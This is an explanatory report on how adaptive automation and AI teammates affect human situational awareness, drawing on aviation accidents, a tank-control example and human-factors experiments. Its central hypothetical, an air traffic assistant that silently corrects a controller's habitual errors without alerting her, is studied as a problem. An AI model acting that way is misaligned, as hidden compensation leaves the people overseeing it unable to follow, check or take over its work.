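# When helpful adaptation by AI teammates erodes human situational awareness

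## What situational awareness is, and how a machine adapts to a person

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a task, what it means and what will come next. Fighter pilots coined the term while trying to explain what makes air combat hard, and researchers who study how people work with machines have since applied it to air traffic control, power plants and medicine. Much of their work concerns automation, because a machine that does part of a job also changes what the person working with it looks at and thinks about. An AI teammate adds to this concern because it can learn one person's habits and work around them.

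In an invented example, an air traffic controller watches a sector of high-altitude airspace on radar. Her job is to prevent conflicts, which CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* describes as two aircraft on course to come too close, usually within five nautical miles of each other. She quickly spots two aircraft that will cross at the same level. But when one aircraft will climb through the level of another that crosses its path, she tends to notice a minute or two later than her colleagues do. An AI assistant logs her work for some months, detects this pattern and begins to resolve those conflicts before she would have noticed them. It holds the climbing aircraft at a lower level for a while or turns the other one by ten degrees. It adds each instruction to a list that she can open to overrule it, but it does not alert her.

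By any measure the control centre is likely to keep, the assistant works. Fewer pairs of aircraft come close, and the controller's shifts are calmer. But she may no longer know the traffic. If the assistant fails, she has to take over a sector it has been rearranging and handle the conflicts she was worst at to begin with. The assistant is a fairly pure example of what this report calls silent compensation, which means correcting a partner's error without telling the partner.

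No one has built a tool quite like this, though some of the parts exist. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an AI system that helps controllers with flight routes and leaves the final decision to them, according to WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026). A European research project called AWARE is closer to the example. According to CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, it combines a controller's gaze with her actions at the workstation to infer her intentions, adapts its support to her needs and can carry out some of her tasks. The University of Zagreb, one of the partners, lists attention tracking among the results. AWARE uses its sensing to respond to the controller's present intentions and workload, not to build a lasting record of her weak spots. Its designers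 also want to detect when she has lost awareness and bring her back into the loop. The same sensors could support the opposite policy, in which the machine detects the gap in her awareness and compensates for it without bringing her back.

### The three levels

The definition that most researchers use goes back to 1988 and to Mica Endsley, an engineer who restated it in her chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). It has three levels. (The literature mostly writes "situation awareness"; the meaning is the same.)

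Perception is taking in the relevant elements. The controller sees that one aircraft is climbing and that another is crossing ahead of it in level flight. Comprehension is working out what those elements mean for her goals. She recognises a conflict, because the first aircraft will climb through the second one's altitude at about the point where their paths meet. Projection is predicting what will happen next. She foresees that the two will be too close in four minutes, and that turning the second aircraft left would send it towards a third.

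The levels need not run in that order. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, point out that the higher levels also direct the lower ones, since what a person expects to happen guides where she looks. In the example, a controller who no longer expects trouble from climbing aircraft has less reason to look at them.

Once the assistant is working, the controller has to be aware of it as well as the traffic. She may perceive both aircraft and still not understand why one has stopped climbing. She may also not know whether the assistant will handle the next such pair or leave it to her. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats awareness of the AI system as a separate requirement, covering its status, its current assignments and what it will do next, and adds that people also need an accurate view of their own capabilities. The controller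 barely had such a view of herself, and she could lose it. If nobody tells her that she spots climbing conflicts late, and the assistant keeps her from ever seeing the consequences, she has no way to find out.

All of this draws on her mental model, her working idea of how the traffic and the machine behave. The model changes slowly and carries over between shifts, whereas awareness is her knowledge of this sector at this moment.

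In the commentary that opened the 1995 proceedings, Charles Billings used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the available information, and actual awareness is what the person has. Billings used the gaps between them to diagnose problems. If actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness, the system presents its information badly or the operator needs training. If attainable awareness falls short of ideal awareness, the information never reached the operator in a usable form.

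An adaptive assistant can cause either gap, and the remedies differ. If it changed flight paths and showed nothing, even a perfect observer would not know why they changed. If it lists every action and the controller stops reading the list, the information is there but she is not paying attention to it. The example falls between the two, because the information is technically available but nothing prompts anyone to open the list.

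Under Endsley's definition of team awareness, which the National Academies adopt, each member needs only the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. If the assistant alone were responsible for the climbing conflicts, the controller could be unaware of them without reducing the team's awareness by this standard. In the example, though, she can overrule the assistant and has to cope when it stops, so she is still responsible for those conflicts and needs to know about them.

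### What awareness is not

A controller's situational awareness is her knowledge of the current situation, which is distinct from her skill. A veteran returning from two weeks' leave is as skilled as before but doesn't know the current situation until she has studied the screen. A trainee may see a conflict coming but have no good idea how to resolve it. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) note in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* that heavy use of automation can erode both skill and awareness. The two losses therefore often occur together and are easy to confuse.

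Workload and awareness can also vary independently. Endsley's chapter describes how a person can be busy and well informed, busy and lost, idle and well informed, or idle and lost. The assistant has made the controller less busy. She may now have time to study the whole sector, or her attention may have drifted, and a workload questionnaire could give the same low score in both cases.

Trust is an attitude towards the machine. The National Academies observe that it affects awareness by affecting where people direct their attention. But a controller who trusts her assistant may still check its work out of habit or professional pride, and one who distrusts it may be too busy to check.

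Performance is the hardest thing to keep separate from awareness, because it is what everybody measures. According to Endsley, good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In her study of aircraft accidents, 26.6% involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to have understood the situation well enough. Poor awareness often does no harm, either. A disoriented pilot is in less danger at high altitude than near the ground, and a fighter pilot who has lost track of the opponent may be fine if the opponent is equally lost. The assistant can also produce a good outcome itself, even when the controller's awareness is poor. Researchers therefore can't tell from the joint safety record whether the controller still knows her traffic, and they need a separate measure of what she knows.

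### Older names for the trouble

Three terms from research on automation will come up repeatedly. They overlap, and writers sometimes use them loosely.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people have difficulty noticing a failure and taking over after automation has been doing the task. In slides from 2000, Endsley attributed it partly to lost skill and partly to lost awareness. She attributed the lost awareness to poor monitoring, changed feedback and the difference between doing a task and watching it. The controller whose assistant fails one afternoon would be an example.

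An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, that the user did not expect from the machine. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. One possible explanation, given in Endsley's slides, is that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation did what its settings called for, but the crew was wrong about which setting was active.

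Complacency is checking automation less often than its actual reliability warrants. Someone who rarely checks a machine that almost never fails may be dividing her attention sensibly. A controller who stops opening the assistant's list is complacent only if the list contains enough mistakes, or serious enough ones, to make checking it worthwhile.

### Three things called adaptation

To describe how a machine adapts, it helps to measure how much it does. Early scales ranged from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Later ones, as Feigh and colleagues recount, added a second dimension for the stage of the work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or acting. The degree of automation combines the machine's authority with how far along those stages it reaches. A display that colours the labels of two converging aircraft has a low degree. One that recommends a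 new flight level and waits for the controller's approval has a higher degree, and an assistant that sends the instruction by itself has a higher one still. The controller's assistant has a high degree for one kind of conflict and almost none for the others, so a single number for the whole system would be misleading.

These scales also leave out responsibility. Feigh and colleagues stress that the agent who performs a task may not be the one responsible for its outcome, and that splitting the two roles creates new work in monitoring, communicating and coordinating. In the example, the assistant performs the task but the controller is responsible for the outcome.

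Now to adaptation itself. The word covers at least three arrangements.

*Adaptive automation* changes by itself how much it does, or which tasks it does, in response to the person, the task or the surroundings. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a system from CODA, a recent European project, that is meant to anticipate problems such as a peak in an air traffic controller's workload and switch on AI tools before the peak arrives. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership behind the project, the assistant might raise the level of automation, enable further tools or ask for the sector to be split. Because the condition that triggers the change is temporary, the tasks can go back to the controller when the rush ends.

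With *adaptable automation*, the person decides when to change what the machine does. She can hand over the climbing conflicts and take them back whenever she likes. Feigh and colleagues credit the distinction between adaptive and adaptable systems to work by Oppermann in 1994. They also point out that directing an adaptable system takes time and attention, which a person has least of when she most needs help.

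*Partner adaptation* means fitting a machine's behaviour to one person's habits, preferences or weaknesses. Two controllers with the same traffic and workload would get different help because their histories differ. The older literature describes something similar in tutoring software, which adjusts to what a student knows in order to correct the student's weaknesses. The controller's assistant instead compensates for her weaknesses, without requiring her to improve.

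These categories overlap somewhat. A system that reads workload from a person's eyes or brain has to be tuned to that person, and a learned profile could decide when a workload trigger fires. Still, it matters in practice whether a system adapts to a passing condition or a lasting trait. When automation responds to workload, the controller presumably still handles every kind of conflict herself in the quiet hours. Partner adaptation can remove one kind from her work at all hours, and it is the kind she most needed to practice.

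Most of the older experiments test adaptive automation. Feigh and colleagues observed in 2012 that earlier accounts of adaptive systems had dealt mainly with how tasks are divided between person and machine, and a literature review by Bernabei (2024) still describes adaptive automation in those terms. The controller's case concerns partner adaptation, for which there is little direct evidence. The National Academies listed as an open research need whether an AI teammate should adapt to the individual, to the role, or to any human who might fill it. TU Delft's *Air traffic control* describes a related question from the MAHALO project, which asked whether automation in air traffic control should be "conformal to the human", transparent, or both. Results from the older experiments therefore apply to the controller's case by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on the experiment.

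Researchers have taken four broad positions that bear on her case. Some argue that silent compensation removes the cues and practice that produce awareness, so the controller loses her grasp of exactly the traffic the assistant handles. Supporters of adaptive automation reply that a machine that steps in only when needed leaves the person doing the task the rest of the time, which keeps her more engaged than fixed automation would. Others care less about how much the machine adapts than about whether the person can see and direct the adaptation. A fourth group thinks lost awareness is the wrong thing to worry about, either because the concept only redescribes the failures it is supposed to explain or because what matters is how well the person and the machine perform together.

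## The case that silent compensation reduces awareness

Researchers who expect harm from an assistant like the controller's draw most of their evidence from older machines such as plant control systems, autopilots and flight computers. Many of these machines corrected problems without alerting anyone, and researchers have spent four decades studying how that affected the people in charge.

### Bainbridge's ironies

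Most versions of the argument go back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who distrust the operator automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator's job becomes mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and the ironies arise because automation makes people worse at both tasks.

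Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An expert who has spent a year watching the plant run itself may overshoot like a beginner. She will also find it hard to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or she has misjudged her own action. She usually takes over because something has already gone wrong, and handling that requires more skill than usual.

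Taking over also requires what Bainbridge called working storage, which is close to what later writers mean by situational awareness. It consists of the predictions and decisions about the process that an operator has worked out from the raw readings and holds in mind, and it takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds must act on very little information.

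On monitoring the machine, Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer decides faster and takes more into account than she does.

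Her remark about feedback control comes closest to silent compensation. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the resulting changes, so that "trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control". She wanted the automation to monitor the plant's variables for unusual movement as well as control them. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because gradual decline under strain, usually a virtue in a human expert, makes a machine's failure harder to spot.

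*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond automation. It objects that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation. An assistant built to compensate for one controller's lateness arguably does the same, because it treats her lateness as a disturbance to cancel.

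### A tank with a slow leak

In a hypothetical example, a tank supplies a process with 40 litres of water a minute, and its inlet valve can let in up to 60 litres a minute. An automatic controller keeps the water at a target level by opening the valve further when the level is low. The controller also adds up the shortfall over time, which allows the valve to settle at a new opening once the level has recovered.

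Now the tank springs a leak, which grows by 1 litre a minute every hour. After *t* hours the leak is *t* litres a minute, so the level holds steady as long as

inflow = 40 + *t*.

The controller can compensate for the leak for 20 hours, until the inflow reaches 60. While the leak is growing, the level is below the target, but by too little for anyone to notice. If the flow is proportional to the valve's opening, the numbers are as follows.

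| Hours since the leak began | Leak (litres a minute) | Inflow (litres a minute) | Valve opening | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 67% | normal |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 83% | normal |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 100% | normal |
| 22 | 22 | 60 | 100% | 120 litres low |
| 24 | 24 | 60 | 100% | 480 litres low |

Once the valve is fully open, the tank loses water at a growing rate. After *x* more hours, it is losing *x* litres a minute and is 30*x*² litres below its normal level.

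Suppose instead that an operator had set the valve by hand to 40 litres a minute and left it there. The level would have begun to fall at once, by the same 30*x*² litres, with *x* counted from the start of the leak. The controller therefore delays the visible symptom by 20 hours without changing it. An operator who notices a drop of 120 litres will notice it at hour 2 without the controller, when the leak is small and the valve has plenty of spare capacity. With the controller, she will notice it at hour 22, when the leak is eleven times as large, the valve has no spare capacity, and the tank has leaked more than 14,000 litres.

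The information was available all along in the valve's position, as the valve opened by about 1.7 percentage points every hour. When feedback control holds one quantity steady by adjusting another, a disturbance shows up in the adjusted quantity instead of the steady one. Engineers therefore can't rely on the level to detect faults in such a loop, but they can compare inflow with outflow, or the valve's actual opening with the opening a healthy plant would need. At hour 5, flow meters would read 45 litres a minute in and 40 out.

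The example also shows why taking over is risky. If an operator switches to manual control at hour 15 and puts the valve back to its usual two-thirds, which was right for the plant as she remembers it, the tank will lose more than 900 litres in the first hour.

In the air traffic example, the spacing between aircraft corresponds to the level, and the assistant's list of instructions to the valve. If lack of practice makes the controller slower at spotting climbing conflicts, the assistant will intervene more often and the aircraft will stay as far apart as before. A supervisor will see no change in the safety record but might see one in the number of instructions on the list.

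### China Airlines 006

Two years after Bainbridge's paper, an airliner nearly crashed in much the same way that the tank runs low. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had detailed flight recorder data, and its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes the flight almost second by second.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The crew had been monitoring automated systems for nearly ten hours. Shortly after 10:11 Pacific time, the automatic throttles commanded more power after some turbulence. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low thrust.

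Uneven thrust turns an aircraft towards the weak engine, and the turn makes it roll the same way. Boeing taught its 747 pilots to counter this with the rudder until the control wheel was roughly level again. The autopilot on this aircraft did not use the rudder, so it could counter a roll to the right only by turning the control wheel left, by no more than about 23 degrees.

At 10:12:30 the control wheel was turned 7 degrees to the left and the aircraft was flying almost level. About ten seconds later the weak engine flamed out. By 10:13:10 the autopilot had turned the wheel to about 20 degrees, and the aircraft was still holding its altitude, banked about 3 degrees to the left. At 10:13:43 the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the autopilot's limit, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right. Its wings were level at 10:13:58, and by 10:14:33 it had banked 23 degrees to the right. When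 the captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, the bank was 64 degrees.

During these minutes the captain was following the engine trouble and, increasingly, the falling airspeed. For most of the period his attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, gave him no reason for concern because it showed level wings or a very slight bank to the left. The heading drifted by about 4 degrees in almost three minutes, which is close to imperceptible. The NTSB found that, apart from the airspeed, only the growing deflection of the control wheel would have shown him that control was getting worse. The wheel was directly in front of him, but it wasn't part of his regular instrument scan, and his hands weren't on it.

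After the captain disconnected the autopilot, the wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed what was left of the autopilot's correction. The first officer told him they were banking right. The horizon line on the captain's indicator swung to vertical, the other two indicators matched it, and the crew believed the instruments had failed. By then the aircraft was in cloud. The flight recorder shows that the wheel was turned to the right, into the roll, for several seconds. The 747 rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the real horizon. Two people were seriously injured, and large pieces of the tail had broken off.

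The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, cited the accident as a case in which either the automation gave no warning that it was at its limits or the crew missed the warning.

Masking explains the early part of the accident better than the later part. Until about 10:14 the captain's instruments gave him little to go on. For the next fifty seconds, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right. It was directly beside the airspeed indicator that he was watching, and he missed it. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also noted that the same engine had lost thrust on two flights earlier that week, and that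 both crews had restarted it and carried on. So the autopilot's compensation did not make an accident inevitable. It used up the period in which the problem was small, and when the problem finally showed on the instruments, the captain was looking elsewhere. (Donald Norman later used the case to argue for better feedback rather than less automation.)

A second accident that people often cite is less clear-cut. On 31 October 1994, an American Eagle ATR 72 was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, in icing conditions with its autopilot on. Ice built up on the wings behind the deicing strips and ahead of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll. After the crew retracted the flaps, the disturbed airflow pulled the ailerons over, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled out of control. All 68 people on board died. The accident fits the argument because pilots can't feel changes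 in the controls while the autopilot is holding them. But the ailerons moved abruptly, and it is hard to know how much warning a pilot flying by hand would have had.

### Machines that change their own role

Unlike the 747's autopilot, which had the same function throughout the emergency, adaptive automation changes its function while the person is working. Charles Billings and David Woods warned against it in 1994. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, quotes their view that automation designed around technology "has tended to decrease human involvement in system tasks" and has thereby impaired awareness. Adaptive automation as it then stood seemed to them a serious potential threat to the authority pilots need to be responsible for safety.

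A pilot's authority depends on her awareness, because she can't direct a division of labour she has lost track of. With ordinary automation, she has to know what the aircraft is doing and how she has set the machine. If the machine changes its own role, she also has to know which tasks are currently hers and what would cause that to change. Three tasks that can each belong to her or to the machine allow eight arrangements, so a machine meant to relieve her also gives her more to track. Citing a 1977 study by Enstrom and Rouse, Bainbridge had already made the similar point that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, or they will have the same trouble as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

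Adaptive automation makes this worse because it typically steps in when the person is busy, so she has to notice the new arrangement just when she has the least attention to spare. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) describe a general pattern of this kind, the escalation principle, in which people have to do more monitoring and communication as trouble in the underlying process grows. Any extra work the machine creates therefore tends to come when people are already busiest.

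How much a person has to track also depends on what the machine reports. Prinzel reproduces Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, in which the computer always informs the person after acting at step 7, but only if asked at step 8. The air traffic controller's assistant is at about step 8, since she learns what it has done by opening the list. Prinzel thought adaptive automation promised to improve awareness, and he took the objections to it as a reason to study it rather than keep it out of the cockpit.

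Most of the evidence on how pilots lose track of automation comes from cockpits that were not adaptive in this sense. Sarter, Woods and Billings reviewed it in a 1997 chapter on automation surprises, and Woods and Sarter summarised the findings a year later. A surprise begins when the crew expects the automation to do something other than what it is set up to do. A pilot may have entered something wrongly, or the system may have changed mode by itself in response to its sensors and internal logic. Pilots described the result with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

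Crews usually discovered the gap when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and rarely from the displays. Likewise, the operator in the tank example learns of the leak from the level, not the valve. A crew that learns of a problem from the aircraft's behaviour may have too little time to recover.

According to Woods and Sarter, the risk of surprise is greatest when a machine acts without having just been instructed to, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The controller's assistant meets all three conditions. It acts by itself, using a profile she may never have seen, and reports to a list she has no particular reason to open.

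These conditions don't usually end in disaster. Woods and Sarter found that coordination between crews and automation occasionally broke down in normal operations, usually without significant consequences, because skilled people caught the problem or worked around it. That helps explain why a gap in awareness can last for years without anyone noticing. It also means that the accidents are little help in estimating how often such failures happen, though they show what can happen.

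In Sarter and Woods's *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), twenty airline pilots flew a scenario in a simulated Boeing 737-300. The scenario included events and questions that tested how well they understood the flight management system, which automates navigation and much of the control of the flight path, and whether they were tracking its current mode. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but many had gaps in their understanding that could cause problems in unusual situations when time was short. An observer who watched only the routine parts of the flight would probably have rated them fully competent.

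### Two experiments on what people miss

Accident reports can't isolate the effect of automation because flights differ in many other ways. Two laboratory studies from the 1990s come closer to isolating it.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make decisions in a simulated car-navigation task, either alone or with an expert system, a program that works out a recommendation from stored rules. The five levels of control ranged from the person deciding unaided to the system deciding everything. At the three levels in between, the system recommended an option, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. Endsley and Kiris asked participants questions to measure their awareness. At some point the expert system failed, and participants had to carry on without it.

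People who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after it failed than people who had been deciding for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation slowed decisions less. Awareness followed a similar pattern, but people's comprehension declined while their perception did not. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from actively working through the information to passively receiving it.

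If people lose comprehension because they have stopped doing the reasoning, the controller's list of what the machine did will only partly restore it. She might read every entry and still know less about the sector than if she had resolved the conflicts herself. Participants in the study who kept a share in the decision lost less comprehension, which suggests a remedy. But everyone knew that the expert system was there and which decisions it was making, so the experiment tests the effect of not deciding, separately from any effect of not being told.

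Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied whether people notice when automation fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), participants worked on three flight-like tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch themselves. Its reliability was constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

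Participants with variable automation caught about four fifths of the malfunctions that the system missed. Those with constant automation caught about a third. Constancy mattered more than quality, because even people whose system missed nearly half of the malfunctions became poor at catching them when its performance never changed. In a further experiment, participants had nothing to do but watch the gauges, and they did well even with constant automation. It seems that people with several things to do move their attention away from whatever the machine handles steadily. (Researchers dispute whether to call this complacency.)

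An assistant that compensates smoothly for one person's weak spot provides this kind of steady help, and an air traffic controller always has other things to do. The experiment therefore suggests that she would be slow to notice if the assistant began to miss climbing conflicts. It doesn't show that she would lose awareness of the traffic in general, because the researchers counted detected failures and did not ask participants what they understood. The sessions also lasted half an hour each, whereas the controller would work with her assistant for months.

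### How far this carries over to a machine that learns one person's habits

The case for harm from partner adaptation is an extrapolation, because none of these machines learned an individual's habits. The tank controller responds to a leak, and the autopilot responded to uneven thrust. Neither the expert system in Endsley and Kiris's experiment nor the gauge monitor in Parasuraman's adjusted to the person's weaknesses. The closest example in this literature is the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner that was entering service when Billings wrote. In certain phases of flight, its automation inferred what the pilots intended and adjusted the aircraft and engines to match the recommended procedures. It made these adjustments based on the phase of flight, not on what a particular captain tended to forget.

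Silent compensation may do more harm when the AI adapts to each person. The 747's autopilot worked the same way for every pilot, so Boeing could teach all of them what to do when an engine failed. A profile built from one controller's history differs from her colleague's and changes as she does, so her instructors can't teach her its limits in advance, and her colleague can't tell her from experience what the AI is likely to do.

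Personal compensation also removes feedback about a person's own errors, which compensating for a leak or a failed engine does not. Bainbridge noted that people in manual control often see the results of their actions within a few seconds, soon enough to correct their errors. When people set up automatic equipment without such feedback, they repeat the same types of error. The controller's assistant likewise removes the feedback that could teach her to spot climbing conflicts sooner.

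There are also reasons to expect milder harm. The captain of Flight 006 had handed over nearly all of the flying, whereas the controller still handles most of her traffic and has to keep most of the sector in mind. Her assistant's role also changes over months, which gives her less to track from minute to minute than automation that switches with her workload. And compensation has prevented accidents as well as concealing problems. Despite his concern, Billings reported that accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of flying with highly automated aircraft. Those who expect harm can accept this, because their argument is about the rare occasions when the machine stops or reaches its limits. But they then have to weigh the harm on those occasions against the benefit on all the others.

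Bainbridge herself cited a study with mixed results. Johannsen and Rouse found in 1981 that pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. But they planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots from flying and given them time to think.

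## The case that adaptive automation keeps people engaged

William Rouse, one of the two researchers behind that study, had argued since 1976 for automation that takes on work when a person needs help and returns it afterwards. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Mark Scerbo and the engineer David Kaber later developed the idea. Its supporters accept that people lose track of tasks a machine does for them, but they blame fixed automation, which does the same share of the work whether the person is overwhelmed or bored. They think a machine can prevent this by handing work back at the right moments.

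Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) made the case for adaptive automation in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, written for the US Navy. They suggested that lost awareness and fading manual skills might be typical of fixed automation. They and others hoped adaptive automation would keep workload and vigilance steadier, preserve skills better and involve people more in the task. Parasuraman and colleagues also admitted that design advice rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, because hardly anyone had tested whether pilots could use such aids well.

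The argument is that the machine takes some of the work at busy times, leaving the person enough attention for the rest, and gives it back at quiet times. Having to look at the raw information, decide and act should then keep the person's skills and understanding of the situation fresh. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a study of the method aboard ships, describes the goal as keeping people within a band of "proper" workload, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army literature review, still recommends automation that adjusts to the pilot's workload in this way.

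Good evidence supports the premise that fixed automation does harm. *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), describes a pooled analysis of 18 experiments, conducted by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. Higher levels of automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. In a simulated reactor shutdown by Jou, Yenn and Yang, graduate students who spent more of the task under full automation performed better and had less to do, but they were less aware of the situation. Adaptive automation can give people a lot of help when they are busy without keeping them under heavy automation all day.

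### How the machine decides when to step in

The simplest trigger is task load, the amount of work arriving. A machine can count the aircraft in a sector or the targets on a screen and step in when the count passes a threshold. This requires no sensors on the person, but it assumes that the same task load burdens everyone equally.

A performance trigger adjusts automation based on how well the person is doing. In experiments from 2011 and 2012, Calhoun and colleagues had participants supervise several simulated drones. Their system raised the level of automation when a participant's performance fell below a threshold and lowered it when performance improved. The drawback is that people have to do badly before they get any help.

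Triggers based on brain activity, heart rhythm or eye measurements could catch overload earlier. Hilburn's *Dynamic decision aiding* used pupil diameter to track mental workload as air traffic changed, and concluded that moving tasks between person and machine can keep workload manageable. But these signals can change within seconds, and speech, movement and emotion also affect them. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of programs that classify workload. The programs averaged 85.6% accuracy in studies that tested them on the same people whose data had trained them, and 80.3% in studies that tested them on new people.

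Some designers therefore combine several signals. Ting and colleagues used heart and brain activity together to decide how much of a simulated cabin air system a computer should control, and people performed better than with a system that reacted only to errors. (People can also trigger the changes themselves, an arrangement with its own supporters.)

Whatever the trigger, the machine repeats a cycle that Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army experiment from 2025, divide into monitoring, estimation and adaptation. Suppose the air traffic controller's assistant worked this way:

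1. Every ten seconds, it records her eye movements and the number of aircraft in her sector.
2. It turns these into an estimate of her workload between 0 and 100.
3. When the estimate passes 70, it tells her that it is taking the climbing conflicts and starts to resolve them.
4. It keeps estimating, and when the rush ends it tells her that the climbing conflicts are hers again.
5. She finds out what it has done with the aircraft still in the sector and which pairs it has left for her.

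Researchers call the 70 an invoking threshold. A single threshold can cause too much switching. If the estimates run 68, 71, 69, 72, 69, 74, the conflicts pass between the person and the assistant five times in fifty seconds. Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, suggested a short delay to make sure that a change in demand will last. Setting a lower threshold for the assistant to step out also helps. If the assistant waits for three readings in a row above 70 before it steps in, and three in a row below 50 before it steps out, those six estimates cause no switches. The drawback is that help arrives at least twenty seconds later in a real rush. O'Hara and Higgins found little research on where to put such thresholds, and none that settled how long each arrangement should last.

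### Ten minutes of manual control

In their 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people with other tasks to do became poor at noticing what an automated engine monitor missed when its reliability stayed constant. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether giving the monitoring task back to people would help. Participants, who were not professional pilots, again kept a target centred and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, this time in three 30-minute sessions.

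Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation resumed. In another group, people took over at the same point only if their monitoring had fallen short of a set standard. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

For the first forty minutes, all the groups were poor at detecting failures of the automation. After the ten manual minutes, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures once the automation was running again. O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%, relative to the earlier detection rate. If people had started by catching a third of the failures, like those with constant automation in 1993, they would have ended by catching about 55%.

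The improvement outlasted the manual period, so those ten minutes apparently changed how people watched the machine afterwards. It is less clear that adapting to the person helped, because the first group, which got the task back on a schedule regardless of performance, also improved. The benefit may therefore come from doing the task manually for a while rather than from choosing the right moment for it. If so, an employer could get much the same effect by having everyone do the task by hand for part of each shift. The experiment measured how many failures people detected, which is only indirect evidence of what they understood.

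At least one other study, co-written by Mouloua, had specifically tested how adaptive automation affects the handling of failures, although O'Hara and Higgins found none. In that study, *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013), four groups got the monitoring task back halfway through, while it stayed automated for a fifth. The groups used either the original simulation software or a newer version, on two types of screen. Returning the task made no significant difference to how many failures people caught. With only sixty participants, the experiment could have missed a real effect, but it was a fairly direct attempt to repeat the most encouraging result in this literature and did not succeed.

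### What people knew about the situation

O'Hara and Higgins describe five experiments that compared awareness under adaptive and fixed automation while people supervised simulated drones or ground robots. Two were Calhoun's. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) had students plan routes, handle messages and spot changes on a map. Automatic target recognition came on when the students missed too many changes. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) had students look for hostile targets and changes on a map, with help that depended on the number of targets on the display. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) had students manage a team of robots, with help only when there were many robots to control.

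| Experiment | Trigger | Awareness compared with fixed automation |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, 2009 | Performance | No significant difference |
| Cosenzo, 2010 | Task load | No difference reported |
| Calhoun, 2011 | Performance | Higher, by participants' own ratings |
| De Visser and Parasuraman, 2011 | Task load | Higher |
| Calhoun, 2012 | Performance | Rated higher, but not significantly |

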